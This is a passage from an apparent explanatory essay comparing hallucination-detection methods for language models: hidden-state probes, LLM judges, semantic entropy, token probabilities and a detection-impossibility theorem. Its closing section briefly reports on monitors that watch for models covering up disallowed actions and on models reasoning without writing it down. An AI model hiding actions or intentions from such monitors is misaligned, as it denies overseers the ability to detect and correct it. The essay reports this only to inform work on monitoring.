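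The probes are much less useful when errors are rare. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated in about one answer in ten, the probe had an F1 of about 0.40 at its default threshold, the same as a check with, for example, 60% recall and 30% precision. Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the F1 to between 0.56 and 0.58. Companies would need to choose their own thresholds.

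A probe does not depend on the generator, but replacing the observer means training a new probe. Even running the same observer at a different numerical precision reduced the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

### A small model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied how a model can have the right information internally and still give a useless verdict. They gave Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not". As in a groundedness check, the correct verdict depends only on text the model receives.

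The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The team tested the probe only on logical structures absent from its training data.

Most of this information also reached the model's output. Just before it answers, the model gives YES and NO a score each, and the difference between them is the margin:

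margin = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers YES if the margin is above zero. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But it was above zero for every problem, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even when the conclusion was invalid.

The correction is to have the model answer YES only when the margin is above a single threshold. A threshold of about 2.93 accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81% with a threshold fitted on 29 logical structures and tested on the thirtieth, with each structure held out in turn. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but only because the team knew that half of the conclusions were valid.

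Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to almost exactly zero, accuracy rose to about 82%, and the ranking of the problems changed much less. The offset also explains much of why prompt wording matters. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero.

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank as models got larger, from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 in Qwen3 4B and 0.008 in Qwen3 8B. The 8B model also gave 113 replies out of 1,200 that contained neither YES nor NO. Using the margin with a fitted threshold avoided this problem and raised the model's accuracy from 85% to 94%.

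A bad threshold may explain why some judges give nearly every answer the same verdict. Gemma flagged almost every answer in the Leiden experiment, but its token probabilities, which the team couldn't use, might still have ranked them fairly well. A bad threshold can't fully explain the results of the prompted judges in the Grounding Probes study, because they ranked the answers badly as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Those judges would need better prompts, training or a probe.

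### When visible features explain the signal

A probe can also succeed by detecting problems that are already visible in the answer. In a second experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the models wrote their own conclusions, and probes tried to predict which ones were correct. A simple classifier that saw only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, did as well as the probes or better. For Qwen3 4B, with careful labels, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe on hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are recognizable from the text alone.

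Label quality also mattered. When the team labeled answers as correct if they contained certain keywords, probes appeared to predict correctness well, partly because the labels depended on wording. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares each detector with a baseline that uses only the text of the responses, and recommends this for studies of hidden states. A detector that does no better than the baseline may just be picking up differences in wording.

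A groundedness probe can reasonably use the text, since the label depends on it, but the probe may use only the answer and ignore the source. In the logic experiment, the probe's AUROC was still 0.817 after the team removed the premises, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. For conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. A company could test a groundedness check in the same way by replacing the returns page with an unrelated one. If the check still accepts "30 days", it is probably judging plausibility.

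A probe could also use answer length as a shortcut. On RAGTruth, length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, since longer answers have more room for errors. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

### The judge's own internals

Two other studies compare judges' verdicts with their hidden states. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models as judges on a benchmark where the better of two answers looks worse on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes on their hidden states agreed 84.6% of the time. Part of that gain came from features such as length. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 80% of the time. After the influence of nine such features was removed, the probes still agreed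 with human labels 68.6% of the time.

The advantage disappeared on two benchmarks where the judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria. That format is closer to a hallucination check, although these benchmarks did not specifically test groundedness. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that hidden states help most when superficial features skew the verdict, which happens more easily when a judge compares two answers.

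Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found a more mixed result on consistency with a source. They had two 27-billion-parameter judges rate news summaries, then trained probes to predict expert ratings. The probes beat the judges' own scores in seven of eight comparisons. On consistency, the criterion closest to groundedness, the probe for Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts better than the model's own scores did (0.694 against 0.532, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exception was Gemma 3, whose own consistency scores agreed better with the experts (0.639) than its probe did (0.557).

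I think a judge does not need the generator's internals to decide whether a supplied source supports an answer. In these studies, the internals that add something beyond a prompted verdict are the judge's own, which a company can use even if its generator runs on someone else's servers. The company can host a small open model as the observer and train a probe on answers that people have labeled. If its judge exposes token probabilities, it can instead start by adjusting the threshold. Both options depend on labels that match the company's own documents and error rates, and Gemma's result is a reason to keep the prompted verdict as a baseline.

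## Whether a judge needs the generator's internals when no source is supplied

A judge with no source text and no search can use only the question, the answer and what it learned in training. In this section, a hallucination is a false statement. The objection that a judge has no access to the generator's internals is stronger here than when a source is supplied, because the judge may not have learned the relevant fact.

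Suppose a user asks two generators when a little-known botanist was born. One learned the date in training and correctly writes "March 12, 1847". The other never saw it and writes "July 3, 1851". The dates look equally plausible. A judge that has learned the correct date can check both answers without the generators' internals. Otherwise it can only guess, though it would have good reason to flag the second date if the internals showed that the generator had invented it.

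The truth of a sentence does not depend on how a generator produced it, any more than its groundedness does. Let F be whether the answer is true, T the text, H the generator's hidden states and W the botanist's real date of birth. Then:

I(F; H | W, T) = 0

A blind judge, which has neither a source nor search, may lack W, and I(F; H | T) can be greater than zero. The generator's internals are then indirect evidence about the missing fact. Their usefulness depends on how often the judge lacks the fact and whether the text or another model provides the same evidence.

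### What a blind judge can do

In two results given earlier, blind judges were fairly good at spotting statements that contradict known facts (GPT-6 Sol) but accepted many unsupported claims in long answers (Claude Opus 4.8).

Obeso and colleagues found a similar contrast between short and long answers when models judged their own text. They asked two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whether a sentence they had just written contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers full of names, dates and citations. The larger model did better. Training the models on labeled examples of this task helped only slightly.

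A model is a poor choice to judge its own text because if it hadn't learned a botanist's birthday when it wrote the answer, it still won't have the date when it checks, whereas another model might. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B learned to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did, so using the stronger model mattered more than using the one that wrote the answers.

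A blind judge can also use the difficulty of the question. Generators often get the birthdays of obscure people wrong, so a judge could reasonably flag any such date. It would catch the invented date but also wrongly flag the recalled one. The style of the answer may help too, as in the earlier experiment where ten visible features predicted errors as well as hidden states did. But style doesn't help the judge tell apart two dates in the same format.

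### Token probabilities and repeated samples

The probabilities a generator assigns to possible answers can help a judge tell whether it recalled a fact or invented it. If the generator recalls a botanist's birth year, it will probably give one year, such as 1847, a high probability, but if it invents the year, it may spread the probability over many years. A judge without access to the probabilities can still detect this spread by sampling the generator's answer repeatedly.

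To calculate semantic entropy, the check first groups answers with the same meaning, so "March 12, 1847" and "12 March 1847" go together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of samples in each group, then:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the first generator is sampled ten times and gives the correct date nine times and another date once. Its semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If the second generator's ten samples contain four different dates, which appear four, three, two and one times, its entropy is 1.28. Ten different dates would give 2.30, and ten identical dates would give 0, even if the date were wrong.

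That last case is common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detection methods on seven sets of questions, using only the text and token probabilities that a commercial interface might return. When a question led to a hallucination, all samples fell into one group between 39% of the time (on ambiguous trivia) and 99% of the time (on summaries of financial texts). On answers by GPT-5.4, the standard form of semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the question set.

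The way the team grouped answers may explain part of this. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped answers with similar enough numbers. Two sentences that differ only in a year can have nearly identical numbers. One hallucination in the study gave the year as 2021 instead of 2022. Checking whether each answer entails the other should separate the two years, but it needs more model calls.

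Token probabilities can still help when all the samples agree. For those answers, an uncertainty score based on token probabilities was typically higher for hallucinated answers than for good ones on six of the seven question sets. But 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the set, looked more certain than the median good answer.

The best method for each question set reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4, so these signals alone would miss many errors in a strong commercial model's answers. Classifiers trained on both kinds of signal scored highest or tied for highest in 11 of 26 combinations of model and question set, more than any other type of method. The sets had only 30 to 200 usable examples each, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

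### Probes that look for invented names and dates

Hidden states contain more detail than next-token probabilities. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that use this detail to flag false names, dates, numbers and citations while the generator is still writing.

For the training data, the team had models write long, detailed answers and labeled each name or date with the web-search check described earlier. A linear probe then reads the hidden state h of each token, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and computes:

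p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated item. A whole name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens.

Using the highest score avoids a problem with labels that cover more text than the error. If the checker marks "born in 2002" as false, the error may be only in the last two digits, and the probe need not give "born in" a high score. Training therefore starts with a label for every token and gradually shifts to requiring only one high score within each false item.

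The team also trained a stronger version of the probe with adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model. These change the hidden states so that the probe can read them more easily. The table gives each method's AUROC on answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
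| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Math problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the long factual answers, at a false alarm rate of 10%, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the false items and semantic entropy caught 39%. But the probes learned from thousands of examples labeled the same way as the test, while semantic entropy used none. Part of the probes' lead may come from learning what the labeling model tends to flag.

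The scores are not directly comparable with those in Pawar and colleagues' study, because Obeso and colleagues scored single names and dates, whereas Pawar and colleagues scored whole answers. Belikova and Rykov explain that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, including what the benchmark counts as an error and whether it scores whole answers or parts of them.

A probe with a high AUROC can still block many correct answers. In one test, the system stopped Llama 3.3 70B and answered "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76% to 19%. Wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to 9%, and correct ones from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for production.

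### Probes that read another model's text

The probes read the generator's internals and did far better than methods that use only its output, which seems to support the objection. But the same team then used each probe to check text that other models had written. In those tests, as in the Grounding Probes study, each probe used the hidden states of the model that read the answer, not the generator's.

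Across five models, the probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for its own model. If an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.86, the probe keeps nine tenths of its advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.50. The probe had no access to the other generators' internals, so most of the signal must come from the text and from the reading model's knowledge of the subject.

Two other patterns fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and every probe did better on text by smaller models than on text by larger ones. A larger model is more likely to have learned the botanist's birthday, and a small one may be unable to confirm a correct fact that a larger generator wrote. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found similar results on trivia questions. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the largest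 model's detector was usually the best for any given generator.

Another possible explanation for the transfer result is that language models are trained on similar text, so they tend to fail on the same questions. A probe on one model might detect that model's uncertainty about the botanist, which would predict the generator's error only because neither model learned the date. The probe would then be useless when one model has learned the date and the other hasn't, which is the case that matters most for the objection.

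Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this possibility with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a particular model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's hidden states, and others used another model's. On the full set of factual questions, probes using another model's hidden states did about as well for two of the three models. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, which could hide an advantage of using a model's own hidden states.

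When the team tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in math. The factual advantage appeared for every combination of models and factual datasets. It grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that a model retrieves facts step by step as it processes a question.

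The objection is therefore partly right. A generator's hidden states can contain information, missing from a similar model's hidden states, about whether the generator knows a fact. But the advantage is modest and applies to about a fifth of factual questions. The probes also had no access to an answer, so the study doesn't measure how much of the advantage would remain if the other model could read "July 3, 1851" and recognize it as wrong.

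### What hidden states add to the other signals

A company that can read hidden states can usually also use the answer, the token probabilities and repeated samples, so the practical question is how much the hidden states add. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on all the other signals, then measured the change in AUROC when they added a prediction based on hidden states.

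The two tasks come from cybersecurity. In open recall, the generator reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and writes its catalog number. The answer counts as an error if it contains a number that doesn't exist in the catalog. In the other task, the generator answers multiple-choice questions. The last column of the table shows how much adding hidden states reduces the classifier's ranking error (1 minus the AUROC), which is the share of pairs of one bad and one good answer that it puts in the wrong order.

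| Generator and task | AUROC without hidden states | AUROC with hidden states | Gain | Reduction in misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

An AUROC of 0.971 can improve by at most 0.029, so a gain of 0.004 is larger than it looks. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains on the two tasks are similar, although those on open recall are imprecise. For Llama, the true gain could plausibly be from 0.001 to 0.008, which would remove between 5% and 26% of the misordered pairs.

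The open-recall task is also unusually easy to check from text. For Qwen, the catalog number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Invented numbers can appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can partly memorize which ones are fake, which it could not do for every false birthday. The label is also narrow, because it does not count a real catalog number for the wrong weakness as an error.

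On multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone did slightly better than all the other signals combined, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.822 for Qwen and 0.792 against 0.769 for Llama. Adding them to the other signals improved the result only modestly, which suggests that much of the information overlaps. Hidden states may therefore be most useful as a replacement for repeated sampling, since a company that already pays for the samples gains less from adding hidden states.

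This study's baseline includes token probabilities and repeated samples, which a blind judge reading one answer doesn't have. When Li and colleagues removed these signals, the baseline got worse and adding hidden states helped more. The study therefore doesn't show that a blind judge would do nearly as well as a probe.

Both generators are also small by current standards, and results for larger models could differ in either direction. In the logic experiment described earlier, probes' advantage over the model's own output shrank as the models grew. But in the study by Obeso and colleagues, probes led semantic entropy on long factual answers by more for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.19) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (0.17).

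### A proof that detectors need examples of errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) also argues that automatic detection is impossible under some conditions, but the argument doesn't depend on access to internals. The paper treats statements as items in a list and considers possible worlds, each making some of them true. The detector isn't told which world it is in. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the generator would ever produce a given statement. It must eventually determine whether the generator ever produces a false one.

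In their example, the statements are whole numbers, and in world 2 the true statements are the multiples of 2. The detector is given numbers such as 2, 4 and 6. A generator that produces only multiples of 4 never hallucinates in this world, while one that produces multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are false. But no list of true statements can rule out world 1, where every number is true, because every such list is consistent with it.

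A detector can succeed in this example, although Karbasi and colleagues say that none can. In world 2, the number 2 must appear eventually and no smaller number ever will, so a detector that always guesses that the world's number is the smallest one seen so far will end up with the right answer. Their general theorem still holds, and a slightly different set of worlds shows why.

Suppose that only 1 is true in the first world, only 1 and 2 in the second, only 1, 2 and 3 in the third, and so on. In one further world, every number is true. The generator can produce any number.

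1. The detector sees 1 again and again. It must eventually decide that the generator hallucinates, because this could be the world where only 1 is true.
2. It then sees 2 again and again. It must eventually reach the same verdict, because this could be the world where only 1 and 2 are true.
3. The examples continue in this way through 3, 4 and every later number.

The list eventually includes every number, so in this world every number is true and the generator has never hallucinated. Yet the detector keeps reporting that it hallucinates, however long the detector runs. A detector that avoided this mistake would fail in one of the other worlds.

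Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives false statements labeled as false. If only 1 and 2 are true, the detector will eventually receive 3 with the label "false". It can then check whether the generator would produce 3, and the check will show that the generator hallucinates. If every number is true, no such label ever appears. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this strategy works for any list of possible worlds. With true statements alone, detection is possible only if the examples eventually reveal which world is the real one, and few collections of worlds meet that condition.

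The generator in this example is the same in every world, so its hidden states are the same too, and reading them would not help the detector. The detector lacks labeled errors, which a probe also needs. Obeso and colleagues got labels for their probe from web searches.

The theorem is about whether a generator ever produces a false statement, and it allows the detector unlimited time, so it doesn't limit a real judge's accuracy on a single answer. Real judges have also been trained on many labeled errors, since ordinary training text includes corrections, fact-checks and lists of common myths.

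### Falsehoods the generator has learned

Internal signals are most useful when the generator guesses. Suppose instead that several websites wrongly give the botanist's birth year as 1874, and the generator learned it from them. It will probably give "1874" a high probability and repeat it in every sample, so its semantic entropy will be zero. Its hidden states may also look normal. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which the internal states behind wrongly recalled facts were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers.

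A search can catch this error by finding a reliable biography, though it can also find the websites that caused the error. A probe on another model might catch it too, if that model learned the right year.

A system that searches only for claims the generator is unsure of would catch many guesses but skip the swapped year and facts that have changed since training, such as a store's return window. Searching for evidence on a random sample of the claims the generator seems sure of would show how often the system misses such errors.

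### Practical limits on using internals

The most obvious limit is that closed models' interfaces don't return hidden states. Even the token probabilities may be incomplete. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, GPT-5.4's interface returned a probability only for the chosen token. On a set of finance and law questions, increasing the number of candidate tokens from one to three raised one method's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72.

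A company can still pass the closed model's answers through an open model and run a probe on the open model. However, this is the hardest combination in the transfer tests, because the open model will often be smaller and have less knowledge than the closed one.

**A new model needs a new probe**, as with the observer models described earlier, but the old labels may still be useful. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when its training answers came from Llama 3.1 8B as when they came from Mistral itself; AUROC differed by at most 0.02.

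Mrykhin and Malykh needed about 85 minutes on one data center chip to train their detector for an 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, but about 27 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model on math problems. A simple linear probe takes much less compute to train.

**New subjects can be a bigger problem for detectors than new models.** Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on two of three subjects (trivia, math and medicine) and tested them on the third. AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, barely better than guessing in most cases. The probes in the Obeso study did much better on unfamiliar medical and math questions, perhaps because their training answers covered many more subjects. A company should test a probe on the kind of questions it handles before relying on it.

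**Adapters can change the generator's answers.** In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, one version of the probe with adapters lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam from 71% to 63%. Adding a penalty for changing the model's output restored the score and reduced the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890. A linear probe avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

Access alone does not remove all these limits. Anthropic can read all of its own models' hidden states and already uses monitors based on them. But in December 2026 its interpretability team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

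Those monitors look for misaligned behavior, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, rather than false statements. The case for reading internals is stronger there. Lindsey explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss what a model intended. A search can't recover an unwritten intention, though it may well find the evidence needed to check a factual claim, such as a botanist's date of birth.
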